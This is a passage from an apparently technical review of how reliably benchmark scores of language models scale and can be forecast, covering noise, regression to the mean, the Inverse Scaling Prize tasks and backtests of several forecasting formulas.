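Kearns's first objection also depends on the purpose of the analysis. In one typical fit, model size explained about 53% of the variation in the main component. That is a problem for a psychologist who wants to identify distinct skills, but a scaling law needs a quantity that rises with scale. Kearns accepts that his criticism is tenuous when applied to scaling within a family. His own model relates parameters to ability in the same way for all families, so it would need family terms to deal with the confounding in the four-point example.

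### Training loss as a common axis

Plotting scores against loss doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. A wasteful family would have a higher loss, but losses on different texts aren't comparable, so a researcher has to measure all the models on the same text. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) show in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* that the choice of text can decide which family looks better.

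One analysis used published results for models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, and on RedPajama, a more varied collection that includes computer code. When loss was measured on C4, both groups followed the same curve on HellaSwag. When loss was measured on code, the C4 models appeared much better, probably because they had seen little code and so had high loss on it. A C4 model with the same loss on code as a RedPajama model would then be better at ordinary English, which HellaSwag tests. On CoQA, a set of conversational reading questions, measuring loss on code instead of C4 reversed which training data seemed better.

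### Too narrow a range of models

Staying within one family removes most of the confounding, but it usually leaves few models and a small range of compute. The three Llama 2 models, for example, all saw 2 trillion tokens and span a factor of ten. Statisticians call the resulting problem range restriction. Suppose that scores rise by 5 points per tenfold increase in compute and scatter around that line with a standard deviation of 5 points. For 30 models spread evenly over the range:

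| Range of compute | Variation explained by compute | 95% interval for the slope |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 10,000 | 57% | 5 ± 1.5 |
| Factor of 10 | 8% | 5 ± 6.2 |
| Factor of 3 | 2% | 5 ± 13 |

Compute has the same effect in all three rows, and the estimated slope is correct on average, but in the lower two rows the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. If the models' compute spans only a factor of ten, matching the top row's precision would take 480 models.

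Lourie and colleagues found a probable case on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. They compared two earlier projects, by Gadre and colleagues (2024) and Magnusson and colleagues (2025), which both trained models on C4 and other web text. To plot the two projects on one axis, they measured the C4 loss of 200 of Magnusson's checkpoints. Those checkpoints showed no trend on BoolQ, but the trend was visible in Gadre's models, which covered a wider range of losses.

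Magnusson's models spanned a factor of 50 in size, from 20 million to 1 billion parameters, but that didn't guarantee a wide enough range of losses. The weaker models may also have improved without scoring above the floor, which is about 50% on a yes-or-no test.

Lourie and colleagues attribute the missing BoolQ trend to the narrow range of losses among Magnusson's models, but the two projects also differed in architecture, prompts and the number of worked examples. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, Magnusson's models produced a clean curve, while the scores of Gadre's models rose and fell. Researchers could test the explanation for BoolQ directly by keeping only the Gadre models whose losses fall within Magnusson's range. If the trend disappeared among them too, the narrow range would be enough to explain why it is missing from Magnusson's results.

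## What happens when tasks are chosen for their striking curves?

The tasks in a scaling study can be as unrepresentative as the models. Suppose a researcher measures a hundred tasks and writes only about those whose scores jumped, fell or followed a perfect line. Noise partly shapes each of those curves, so the same tasks will usually look more ordinary when measured again. This is the same regression to the mean that affects model variants.

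Suppose that the true gains between two model sizes average 5 points across tasks, with a standard deviation t of 5 points. Every task has 100 questions and scores near 50%, so the noise in a measured gain has a standard deviation s of 7.1 points. If both are normally distributed, then

expected true gain = average gain + k · (measured gain − average gain), with k = t²/(t² + s²)

Here k is 25/(25 + 50), or one third, so a task whose score fell by 10 points has an expected true gain of 5 − 15/3 = 0. About 4 tasks in 100 would show a fall of at least 10 points, but only about 1 in 740 would truly lose that much. With 1,000 questions per task, k rises to 0.83, and the same measured fall implies an expected true loss of 7.5 points.

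Choosing tasks for their clean lines is just as suspect. If the true trend is straight and each plot shows five models, the tenth of tasks with the cleanest lines will have less than half the scatter that noise normally produces. If those tasks were rerun, their scatter would return to the normal level.

### Do gains on a task predict further gains?

An analysis posted online in 2022 concluded that recent improvement on a task does not predict improvement with the next model. If some tasks are easy to improve on and others are hard, a task that improved quickly from a small model to a medium one should improve quickly again with a large one. The analysis tested this on published results for DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla and Google's PaLM. Across BIG-Bench tasks, the gain up to the 7-billion-parameter Gopher had no correlation with the gain from there to the 280-billion-parameter version.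 The same was true across MMLU subjects and for the step from Gopher to Chinchilla. For PaLM, the gain from 8 to 62 billion parameters explained only 4% of the variation in the gain from 62 to 540 billion.

The trouble is that the two gains share a score. Write each of the three scores as a true level T plus independent noise e:

first gain = (T₂ − T₁) + (e₂ − e₁)

second gain = (T₃ − T₂) + (e₃ − e₂)

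The middle model's noise e₂ raises the first gain and lowers the second by the same amount. If nothing truly changes and each score has noise variance s², the covariance of the gains is −s² and each gain has variance 2s², so

correlation = −s² / 2s² = −0.5

The analyst used this fact as a defence. Very noisy scores should give a clearly negative correlation, so a correlation of zero could not be due to noise. But that holds only if noise dominates *both* gains. If the true gains have variances v₁ and v₂ across tasks and a correlation of r, then

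correlation of measured gains = (r√(v₁v₂) − s²) / √((v₁ + 2s²)(v₂ + 2s²))

The correlation between first and second gains can be zero because real persistence cancels the effect of noise. If true gains have a standard deviation of 5 points and the noise in each score has one of 3 points, this happens when the true gains correlate at r = 0.36. The correlation can also be close to zero because the first gains vary only through noise (v₁ = 0), while the second gains vary widely for real. With the same noise and a standard deviation of 15 points in the true second gains, the correlation is −0.14. Across about 60 tasks, its standard error is 0.13, so it can't be distinguished from zero.

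The second case fits Gopher well. Several readers of the analysis pointed out that the versions with up to 7 billion parameters scored close to chance on multiple-choice tasks, and that the next version was 39 times larger. The formula also implies that the correlation should turn negative when only the small models are included, and one reader found that it did.

Others suspected that the percentage scale was the problem. The analyst converted the Gopher scores to logits and still found no correlation. Subtracting 14 points from every MMLU score before converting them, to correct for the floor, made no difference. Fourteen percent was the lowest score of any model on any subject, but guessing earns 25%, so models that were guessing remained well above the assumed floor. On PaLM's language tasks, a reader who set the limits at 13% and 95% got slightly better but still poor predictions.

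Changing the scale could not have fixed the Gopher comparison, because if two models are both guessing, the difference between their scores is uninformative in any unit. So the zero correlation is good evidence that one pair of models is a bad basis for a forecast about a single task. It is little evidence about forecasts from a longer series of models, which the next section covers.

The shared score also affects tasks that seem to get worse. If noise alone made the score fall between the first two models, the third model's score will on average recover half of the drop. Noise therefore creates shallow U-shaped curves, and anyone who reports a U has to show that it is deeper than noise alone would produce.

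### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Inverse scaling means that larger models do worse on a task. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports on a public contest to find examples. Each entry included at least 300 test questions, an argument for the task's importance, and plots of how OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored. The organisers received 99 submissions over two rounds and gave 11 of them a third prize. None met the criteria for a first or second prize.

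The contest deliberately selected tasks for their striking curves, but the organisers took precautions. They ran the submissions on private models from Anthropic and on DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, so that a task that only exploited a quirk of GPT-3 would fail. They also had people answer a sample of the questions, and their answers matched the answer keys 98 to 100% of the time. This check matters because a true-or-false test with swapped labels would almost certainly show inverse scaling.

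However, the held-out models were not entirely unseen, because first-round entrants received results across various models and could revise their tasks for the second round. The contest also can't show how common inverse scaling is, because entrants searched for tasks that showed it. Studies that reuse the winning tasks have the same selection bias. For example, *Emergent inabilities? (2023)* examined how inverse scaling develops over training, using the ten multiple-choice winners and TruthfulQA, where researchers had already reported inverse scaling.

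Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, provided a better retest. They ran the winning tasks on PaLM, whose largest version used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. By their count, four of the eleven tasks still got worse with size, six first got worse and then better, and one improved throughout. Ten of the tasks use accuracy:

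| Task | Questions | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated questions (NeQA) | 300 | 43.7% | 46.3% | 29.0% | 40.0% | U-shaped |
| Changing a famous quote (Memo Trap) | 936 | 54.6% | 33.5% | 31.0% | 40.2% | U-shaped |
| Rounding to significant figures (Sig Figs) | 20,897 | 40.8% | 37.8% | 26.8% | 59.9% | U-shaped |
| Judging bets by expected value (Hindsight Neglect) | 315 | 46.7% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 88.3% | U-shaped |
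| Repeating text with its errors (Resisting Correction) | 7,344 | 92.6% | 72.8% | 76.7% | 82.7% | U-shaped |
| A rule of logic (Modus Tollens) | 1,236 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 57.7% | 76.0% | U-shaped |
| Redefined symbols (Redefine) | 1,244 | 71.5% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 44.1% | inverse |
| Choosing useful information (Into the Unknown) | 1,824 | 50.4% | 49.6% | 36.0% | 36.7% | inverse |
| Breaking a pattern (Pattern Match Suppression) | 1,428 | 4.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | inverse |
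| Arithmetic with misleading examples (Repetitive Algebra) | 1,000 | 22.0% | 39.9% | 44.6% | 90.6% | positive |

If the original falls were mostly luck, regression to the mean implies that PaLM should not show them at the sizes where other families did. If the falls and the later reversal are real, PaLM should show the falls too, and only a more capable model should recover.

PaLM's results mostly support the second account. On eight of the ten tasks, accuracy fell by 14 points or more between the smallest model and one of the two middle ones. The standard error of such a difference is about 4 points on the shortest test and much less on the others. The original fall disappeared only on Repetitive Algebra, and a difference in how Google trained PaLM could explain that just as well as luck.

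The recoveries are also too large to be explained by noise. The weakest is NeQA, which gained 11 points from its lowest score, with a 95% interval of about ±8. Measuring from the lowest score slightly exaggerates the rise. Modus Tollens is a special case because the right answer to every question is "Yes". A model can score 100% by always answering "Yes" or zero by always answering "No", so the task's 1,236 questions provide hardly more information than one.

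Wei and colleagues speculate that medium-sized models master an easier "distractor" task, much as Wu and Lo proposed for hard multiple-choice questions, and that larger models solve the real task. For example, a medium-sized model asked to express 93786.33378597 to two significant digits picks 93786.33, which has two decimal places, instead of 94000.

The division of the eleven tasks into groups of four, six and one is less certain than the reversals themselves. Pattern Match Suppression had already reached the floor at 8 billion parameters, and Into the Unknown is flat between the last two models. Prompt Injection, the eleventh task, is measured by loss instead of accuracy. The four models' losses are 0.3, 1.8, 2.2 and 1.7, so the last model improves on the third, but the task counts as inverse. Only two of the six U-shaped tasks, Sig Figs and Hindsight Neglect, end above the smallest model's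 score.

The trend also doesn't reverse at the same scale on every task. Performance on three tasks had already begun to recover at 62 billion parameters, with about half the compute of the largest models in the contest. McKenzie and colleagues could test GPT-4 on only five tasks. It was nearly perfect on Modus Tollens but scored below chance on Memo Trap, worse than every GPT-3 model.

The trends also depend on the prompt. When Wei and colleagues put one worked example before each question, the four inverse tasks became U-shaped or flat. On Pattern Match Suppression, the largest model's score rose from 0.1% to 24.4% when each question had a different random example, but only to 0.2% when every question had the same example.

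### Inverse scaling on 7.7% of ordinary questions

In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) looked for inverse scaling on individual questions from standard benchmarks, including GSM8K and BoolQ. He ran 31 models on 1,485 questions and labelled a question inverse if small models (up to 10 billion parameters) beat large ones (at least 70 billion) by more than five points on average. He found 115 such questions (7.7%), with an average gap of 28.4 points.

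Five points is a very low threshold for a single question, which each model gets either right or wrong. The appendix reports 10 small models and 11 large ones, but its list contains 19 small and 4 large. With four large models, one more failure changes their average by 25 points.

Luck alone could make some questions look inverse. Suppose that small models have a 65% chance of answering any question correctly and large models an 80% chance, so that size helps equally on every question. If the models' errors are independent, about 18% of the questions would still count as inverse, whether the groups have 19 and 4 members or 10 and 11. With 19 and 4, the average gap on those questions would be about 21 points. Real questions differ in difficulty and real models share mistakes, so these figures aren't an estimate for Hakim's data. But they show that neither 7.7% nor 28.4 points is evidence of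 inverse scaling by itself.

The paper's significance tests don't help, because they compare small and large models on questions that Hakim selected because the small models did better on them. For the same reason, the fact that all 115 gaps favor the small models isn't evidence either.

Hakim argues that large models miss questions they could get right because they write too much. To test this, he gave seven models the 115 questions again and asked for brief answers. Accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5% for the large models and fell by 3.1 points for the small ones. On the questions from GSM8K and MMLU's science subjects, the large models overtook the small ones.

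Regression to the mean also predicts this pattern. The models always chose their most probable next token, so repeating the original prompt should repeat the original mistakes. *Any* new prompt lets the large models retry questions that were selected because they had failed them. If large models are better on average, they should then overtake the small ones. The two reversals are also based on only 13 and 11 questions. Hakim chose large models partly because they had a stronger tendency to overthink, and acknowledges that this makes the measured effect an upper bound.

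Some of the effect may still be real. On BoolQ, the gap did not shrink under the brief prompt, which we would not expect from chance alone. Testing a reworded prompt without a length limit on the same 115 questions would show how much of the improvement comes from brevity. Running the brief prompt on all 1,485 questions would show whether it helps large models in general.

### How many tasks follow a smooth trend?

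Choosing tasks for their clean curves creates the opposite problem. In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters and tested them on 46 tasks. To measure "signal, not noise", they based their main forecasts on average results across the 17 tasks on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points above chance. They report that adding tasks near chance did not invalidate their results.

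The rule can be met by chance, since it depends on the best of 24 models. On a four-option test with 100 questions, there is a roughly 30% chance that at least one of 24 independent guessers meets it. With 1,000 questions, the chance is practically zero.

Lourie and colleagues re-examined all 46 tasks and found that only 18, or 39%, improved along a smooth, predictable line after a transformation of the loss. They sorted the other 28 into inverse, nonmonotonic, noisy, trendless and "breakthrough" curves. Breakthrough curves are those that an S-curve fits better. They conclude that irregular scaling is common.

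The categories come with plots but no stated numerical rule for assigning tasks to them, so another researcher might sort some tasks differently. A task's category also depends on both the task and the test used to measure it. Suppose the true score rises steadily from 45% to 55% over the range of models. With 1,000 questions, the trend explains about 77% of the variation in scores, and the task looks predictable. With 100 questions, the trend explains 25%, and the same task looks noisy. A hard task can also look trendless while the models' scores are at the floor, then look like a breakthrough once they rise above it.

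With few models, noise alone can produce most of the curve shapes. The scores of three equally able models can come in six orders, all equally likely. One is a steady rise, one is a steady fall, and the other four are nonmonotonic. Gadre's plots contain many more models, so a false trend is less likely, but noise can still hide a weak true trend.

Gadre's project shared ten tasks with another project, and Lourie and colleagues show three whose trends differed between the two, including the BoolQ and CommonsenseQA cases described earlier. The projects' set-ups also differed, so this isn't a pure retest, but it suggests that the 39% applies to one set of experiments rather than to benchmarks in general.

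Noise doesn't fully explain the irregular tasks either. Gadre and colleagues predicted their largest models' average error rate on the 17 tasks to within 3% of its true value, but their predictions for HellaSwag were off by 26 to 82%, depending on the training data. The largest of these errors are too big for sampling error to explain. The average is easier to predict because some tasks beat their predicted curve while others fall short. An accurate forecast of the average therefore gives little assurance about any one task, such as a test of a dangerous capability.

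### How to test a striking curve

The simplest safeguard is to select tasks using half of their questions and measure the gain on the other half. Suppose two models are equally good and score about 50% on each of 100 tasks, with 100 questions per task. The task with the biggest apparent jump on the first half of the questions will show a gain of about 25 points there, but its expected gain on the second half is zero. Using only half the questions makes each result noisier, but researchers can reduce the noise by swapping the halves and averaging the two results.

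Splitting the questions doesn't show whether a result came from luck in training. If one run happened to produce a model that is bad at negation, that model will do badly on both halves. To find out whether size was the cause, a developer has to train more models with different random seeds, then select the task on some seeds and test it on the others. A claim that the trend holds for models in general also has to be tested on a model family that wasn't used in the selection. PaLM served this purpose for the prize tasks.

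Researchers can avoid this selection by naming their tasks before they see any results. If they explore first, they should publish the curves for every task they tried. A reader who knows that a surprising fall was picked from 46 tasks can then account for the roughly two that would show a significant change by chance at the usual 5% level. To keep the risk of even one false alarm near 5%, a change should exceed about 3.3 standard errors instead of 2.

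A researcher who has results for every task can also correct the striking ones by shrinkage, using the formula for the expected true gain. The noise variance s² follows from the number of questions, and subtracting s² from the variance of the measured gains gives t². If the measured gains have a mean of 5 points and a standard deviation of 9, and the noise has a standard deviation of 7.1, then t² = 81 − 50 = 31 and k = 31/81 ≈ 0.38. A measured jump of 25 points then shrinks to 5 + 0.38 × (25 − 5), or about 13 points.

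This correction assumes that true gains follow a bell curve. If most tasks improve slowly and a few improve sharply, it will shrink the real jumps along with those due to chance. Researchers can distinguish the two only with new questions or new training runs.

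## How accurate are forecasts made from benchmark curves?

Forecasters can backtest a method on existing models by fitting the curve to smaller or older ones, predicting the scores of larger or newer ones, and measuring the error. The error means little unless we also know which models they held out and how far those models lie beyond the fitted ones. Some of the backtests below extend to only seven times the largest compute used in the fit, while others extend to two hundred times.

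### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

Lukas Finnveden made one of the first long-range forecasts in December 2020, in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*. All eight GPT-3 models he used had trained on 300 billion tokens. This was more than is compute-efficient for the small models, so they performed better than efficiently trained models of the same size would have. Because a plot of scores against size would have understated the gain from scale, he plotted scores against training loss, then used the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues to estimate how much compute a lower loss would require.

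He guessed the maximum scores he used for rescaling. Where a human score existed, he assumed the maximum was about 5% above it, and for translation he chose 55 on the usual BLEU scale, somewhat arbitrarily. He then averaged 11 categories with equal weight. Weighting every benchmark equally instead would have made the average accelerate more sharply at the end, because arithmetic had ten benchmarks, compared with about 4.5 in the average category, and its scores had only just begun to rise from their minimum.

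He concluded that reaching near-maximum scores would take at least 1,000 times as much compute, at a cost of about $1 billion in 2020 prices. He thought it more likely than not that 100,000 to 1 million times as much would be enough.

Finnveden added Google's PaLM to the plots in 2022, then PaLM-2 and GPT-4 in May 2023. The compute used for PaLM-2 was not public. He estimated it at between 3.9 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP from a leaked report of the model's size and data, and PaLM-2's average score fitted the trend if the true figure was in that range. OpenAI had reported GPT-4's scores on only four of his more than 20 benchmarks. GPT-4 beat the trend on ARC-Challenge, matched it on HellaSwag, and fell short on WinoGrande and DROP, while its average was on trend.

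This is encouraging, but it isn't a clean test of the 2020 curves. By 2023 Finnveden had switched to newer scaling laws from DeepMind's Chinchilla project, which predicted faster progress even before he added any new models. He had also included PaLM in the fit. GPT-4's estimated compute of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is about eight times PaLM's, so the curve had to extend less than one order of magnitude beyond PaLM.

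### Why averages are easier to predict than single tasks

David Owen ran a more systematic backtest in Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023). He collected results for 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, covering five orders of magnitude of compute. Because developers split compute differently between model size and training data, he estimated each model's loss from its size and data, then calculated how much compute an efficiently trained model would need to reach that loss. He fitted S-curves to the weaker models and held out the stronger ones.

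On aggregate benchmarks such as BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), the forecasts for one order of magnitude ahead missed by 6 percentage points on average, and the error grew for forecasts further ahead. A later steep rise was also hard to predict if the fitted models all scored low.

Single tasks were harder to forecast, with an average error of 18 points over the same distance in Owen's 2024 version of the paper. A minority of large errors raises that average, since Epoch AI reports errors below 10% on more than half of the tasks. The worst errors were concentrated among multiple-choice tasks. The single-task forecasts still beat both chance and a simple per-task average. This result qualifies the online analysis from 2022, in which past gains on a task did not predict later ones. That analysis compared only two or three models at a time, and a longer series contains a usable but imperfect signal.

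How much an average gains from cancelling errors depends on how closely the errors are related. Suppose that forecasts for K tasks each have an error with standard deviation s, and that any two errors have correlation ρ. The error of the average then has standard deviation

s · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

With 20 tasks and s = 18 points, the typical error of the average is 4 points if the task errors are independent, 7 if their correlation ρ is 0.1, and 13 if ρ is 0.5. Adding tasks never reduces it below s√ρ. A new training method that helps on every task causes this kind of shared error. Averaging therefore reduces errors specific to individual tasks, but not those caused by a change in how developers build models.

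### From compute to loss, and from loss to accuracy

Many forecasters predict a model's loss first and then convert it into a score. Gadre and colleagues used this formula for the second step:

average error = ε − k · exp(−γ · loss)

Here ε is the error rate of a very weak model, and k and γ set how far and how fast the error falls as the loss improves. All three are estimated in the fit, so the data must contain enough information to determine the floor.

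Their best-known result is a forecast for a model with 6.9 billion parameters, which used about 20 times as much compute as all the fitted models together. The predicted average error over 17 tasks was within 0.05% of the true value, in relative terms. That precision was partly luck. When they removed the largest fitted model, with 1.4 billion parameters, from the second step, the forecast was off by 10.64%. Predicting the loss itself took much less compute. They got within 0.7% for a model that needed 300 times as much compute as the fitted ones.

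Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tried to predict performance on individual tasks. They trained a ladder of 16 small models, with four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and four amounts of data per size. They held out two OLMo 2 models as targets, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and the other with 13 billion trained on 5 trillion. These used about 80 and 200 times the compute of the largest ladder model. Training the whole ladder took less than 1% of the compute used for the two targets.

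The first step predicts a *task loss*, which measures how little probability the model gives to the text of the right answer:

task loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E the loss that would remain with unlimited scale. The second step converts it with an S-curve:

accuracy = b + a · σ(k(L₀ − task loss))

where b is the floor, a + b the ceiling, L₀ the midpoint and k the steepness. The table gives the relative errors of each step for the 7-billion model, with the second step measured as if the true task loss had been available:

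| Task | Error of step 1 | Error of step 2 | Predicted score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.3% | 48.4% | 49.0% |
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.1% | 82.5% | 81.3% |
| PIQA | 2.0% | 2.3% | 81.2% | 82.0% |
| Social IQa | 4.3% | 4.7% | 58.7% | 59.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 1.0% | 75.7% | 72.6% |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3% | 8.2% | 44.2% | 49.4% |
| ARC-Easy | 13.3% | 4.5% | 76.6% | 84.6% |
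| ARC-Challenge | 7.0% | 7.6% | 51.5% | 61.9% |

The first four forecasts are within about a point of the actual scores, but not all for the same reason. On Social IQa, step 1 predicted too high a loss, which lowers the predicted score, but step 2 predicted too high a score for a given loss, so the two errors largely cancelled. On ARC-Challenge, both steps made the predicted score too low, so the errors added up.

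A forecast's error should also be compared with the change it was meant to predict. Bhagia and colleagues' noise figures imply that their largest ladder model scored about 36% on MMLU and 40% on ARC-Challenge. The forecast therefore predicted nearly all of a 13-point rise on MMLU but only about half of a 22-point rise on ARC-Challenge.

Fluctuations in the loss gave a partial warning of which tasks would go badly. Across ten tasks, the error of step 2 tended to be larger when the loss fluctuated more over the last ten checkpoints of the largest ladder model (a correlation of 0.82). The main results leave out two of those tasks, BoolQ and WinoGrande, because the ladder models did not improve steadily on them.

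### How the second step inherits floors and ceilings

Converting a loss to a score brings back every problem of the S-curve. Take a four-option test with a ceiling of 95%, a midpoint at a loss of 1.0 and a steepness of 6. If step 1 misses the loss by 0.05, the predicted score changes as follows:

| True loss | Score | Error caused by a loss error of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 26.9% | 0.5 points |
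| 1.0 | 60.0% | 5 points |
| 0.4 | 93.1% | 0.5 points |

A mediocre loss forecast looks excellent when benchmark scores are near their limits, but poor when they are in the middle of the range. A low error on a nearly saturated test is therefore little evidence that the forecasting method works.

When the small models all score near the floor, their scores don't show where the ceiling is. Bhagia and colleagues dealt with this by adding an artificial data point with a loss of zero and an accuracy of 100%. That point hardly affects the fit if the some 1,400 real points already show the curve, but if the small models are still near the floor, it may be almost all that sets the upper limit. That limit will then be too high if the answer key contains errors.

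They also avoided much of the floor by using cloze scoring. Models can pick answers by letter only once they reach several billion parameters, so their ladder could not have forecast MMLU in the letter format.

Bhagia and colleagues chose which loss to use in their forecasts based on the target models' results, which makes their backtest look better than a real forecast would. They tried both the task loss and the loss on C4 web text. Averaged over the eight tasks, the C4 loss gave a relative error of 3.0% for the smaller target model and 5.4% for the larger one, against 5.9% and 6.1% for the task loss. They kept the task loss because it was more accurate on MMLU, the task they cared about most. Someone forecasting before the target models existed could not have made this comparison.

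### Fitting compute to accuracy directly

Krajewski and colleagues skip the loss. They rescale accuracy for chance, call the result Q, and fit

−log Q = A/C^α

where C is training compute. This has only two free parameters. If α is 0.3, ten times the compute halves −log Q, which is the same as taking the square root of Q. A model at 25% would then go to 50%, 71%, 84% and 92% with successive tenfold increases.

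The curve is S-shaped on a logarithmic compute axis, but not symmetrical. If u = A/C^α, then Q = exp(−u), and the slope against the logarithm of compute is α · u · exp(−u). The slope is largest at u = 1, where Q is 1/e, or about 37%, whereas a logistic curve is steepest at 50%. The curve rises from the floor more abruptly than a logistic curve and approaches the ceiling more slowly.

They fitted runs with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and held out runs with up to 6.7 times as much. In the comparison of methods, the direct fit missed by 1.5 points on average, while two-step fits missed by 4.4 points with a straight line for the second step and 4.7 with an S-curve. (In another comparison in the paper, the direct fit's average error was 2.0 points over twelve benchmarks.) The largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K.

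Bhagia and colleagues found the reverse. When they merged their two steps into one formula, the errors for the smaller target grew on four of the eight tasks, and the fit failed on CommonsenseQA. But their merged formula had seven free parameters and only 16 data points, since it could not use intermediate checkpoints. Krajewski and colleagues fitted two parameters to dozens of runs at a fixed ratio of data to model size, and their targets were far closer to the fitted models. The evidence supports a direct fit for a short extrapolation from many similar runs, but it doesn't settle which method is better at a hundred times the compute.

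How closely a formula fits existing models is a poor guide to how accurate its forecasts will be. In the same experiments, a more flexible curve with a break in it fit better than the simple formula, explaining 99.3% of the variation among the fitted models compared with 98.6%. But its forecasts were worse, with an average error of 2.0 points compared with 1.5.

### Dated forecasts for AI agents

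Developers of frontier models rarely publish training compute, so a forecaster may have to start from the release date. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six ways to predict a benchmark score from compute or release date. Two predict the score directly. Two first predict a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, and two first predict the main component of its scores on other benchmarks, which is the measure that observational scaling laws use. The four indirect methods use a straight line to relate date or compute to the intermediate measure, and an S-curve to relate that measure to the score.

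They tested the routes on 38 models and six benchmarks. After sorting the models by release date into four groups, they fitted the first group and predicted the second, fitted the first two and predicted the third, and so on. Only models that set a record counted towards the error. The typical (root-mean-square) errors, in points, were:

| Route | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
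| Through Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through main component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release dates predicted scores well here partly because the forecasts were for record-setting models, each of which by definition scores higher than those before it. For models in general, release date was the worst of four predictors, because weak models are released all the time. The ranking of the forecasting methods is uncertain, since there were few record-setting models and some test periods lasted only two months.

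Pimpale and colleagues then predicted Elo from date, and score from Elo, for three benchmarks of AI agents, which are models that work through a task with tools such as a command line. The benchmarks were SWE-bench Verified, Cybench, which tests cybersecurity, and RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research and gives human experts a score of 1. They made one forecast for agents with a simple set-up and another for agents with the best published set-ups. With the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the simple set-up solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, while the best public one solved 62.2%.

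| Benchmark | January 2026, simple set-up | January 2026, best set-up | Later milestone | Forecast date (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90%, best set-up | March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90%, best set-up | December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | no forecast | 1.0 | December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

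The SWE-bench Verified forecast for January 2026 was somewhat high. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a score of 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, six points below that forecast.

A fault in the benchmark may explain the gap. Pimpale and colleagues assumed a maximum score of 100%, but OpenAI's later audit suggests that it may be nearer 83.6%. If so, a score of 80.9% is about 97% of the maximum, and the forecast could have overestimated the score while underestimating the models' ability.

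The assumed ceiling also changes the forecast. Suppose the best score rises from 30% to 60% in a year and ability grows steadily. With a ceiling of 100%, the logit rises from −0.85 to 0.41, and an equal rise the next year would bring the score to 84%. With a ceiling of 83.6%, the same calculation gives 77%. The two observed scores are not enough to tell which forecast is better.

### Can a formula predict a break?

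All the curves so far are smooth, with a single bend at most in each direction. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that can change course. It joins several power laws, each a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. With one break it is

y = a + b · x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

where y is an error or another measure of performance, x is compute or size, and a is the limit that y approaches. The break is at x = d. Before it the slope is −c₀, and after it −(c₀ + c₁). A small f makes the break sharp. Since the slope can change sign, the formula can also describe performance that gets worse before it gets better.

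Caballero and colleagues tested their broken neural scaling law against four earlier formulas on held-out points at larger scale. It extrapolated best on 69% of image-classification tasks and 75% of language tasks. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several inputs at once, such as model size, data and training steps. Its formula did best on 14 of 23 image tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks, but most of the alternatives were simplified versions of the same formula, and the established formulas did not do best on any task.

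Counting wins doesn't show how large the errors were, and in both cases the inventors of the formula ran the comparison. Krajewski and colleagues ran a more independent test. Across their twelve benchmarks, the formula with one break and their simple power law each won six, and the power law had a slightly lower average error.

To see whether such a formula can predict a break that hasn't happened yet, consider how much the break changes the curve beforehand. The last factor in the formula is 1 if there is no break. With c₁ = 0.5, it lowers the part of the curve above a by the following amounts:

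| Break | At a tenth of the break's scale | At half of the break's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual (f = 1) | 4.7% | 18% |
| Sharp (f = 0.2) | 0.0001% | 0.3% |

A gradual break in a benchmark curve can be detected early, but a sharp one can't be detected until models have almost reached it, because until then its effect is far smaller than ordinary noise.

Caballero and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2026 with a toy problem. They trained small networks to decide whether four relevant bits among 40 contain an odd number of ones, a task on which the loss does not visibly improve for the first few hundred training steps. Their formula extrapolated the results well, but each point was an average over more than 100 training runs, which removed most of the noise. Even on simulated data with no noise, equivalent to averaging infinitely many runs, the formula could extrapolate past the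 break only if the fitted points were close enough to it.

None of these methods predicts a sharp break that does not show up in the existing data. A developer with one training run per model size will miss breaks that a hundred runs might reveal.

### Choosing the range, the interval and the upper limit

The fit should start where scores are clearly above chance. Krajewski and colleagues drop results less than 5 points above chance because the weakest scores distort the fit. Cutting by score keeps small models that scored well by luck, though, so it's safer to drop every model below some level of compute. When the budget for small runs is limited, Bhagia and colleagues recommend spending it on larger models rather than on training the same models for longer, because larger models improved their forecasts more.

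The backtest should extrapolate as far as the forecast does. The error two months ahead is weak evidence of the error two years ahead. Similarly, someone planning a run with a hundred times the compute should hold out the top two orders of magnitude of compute, even if that leaves few points for the fit. The forecaster should also fix the formula, the tasks and the type of loss before looking at the held-out scores.

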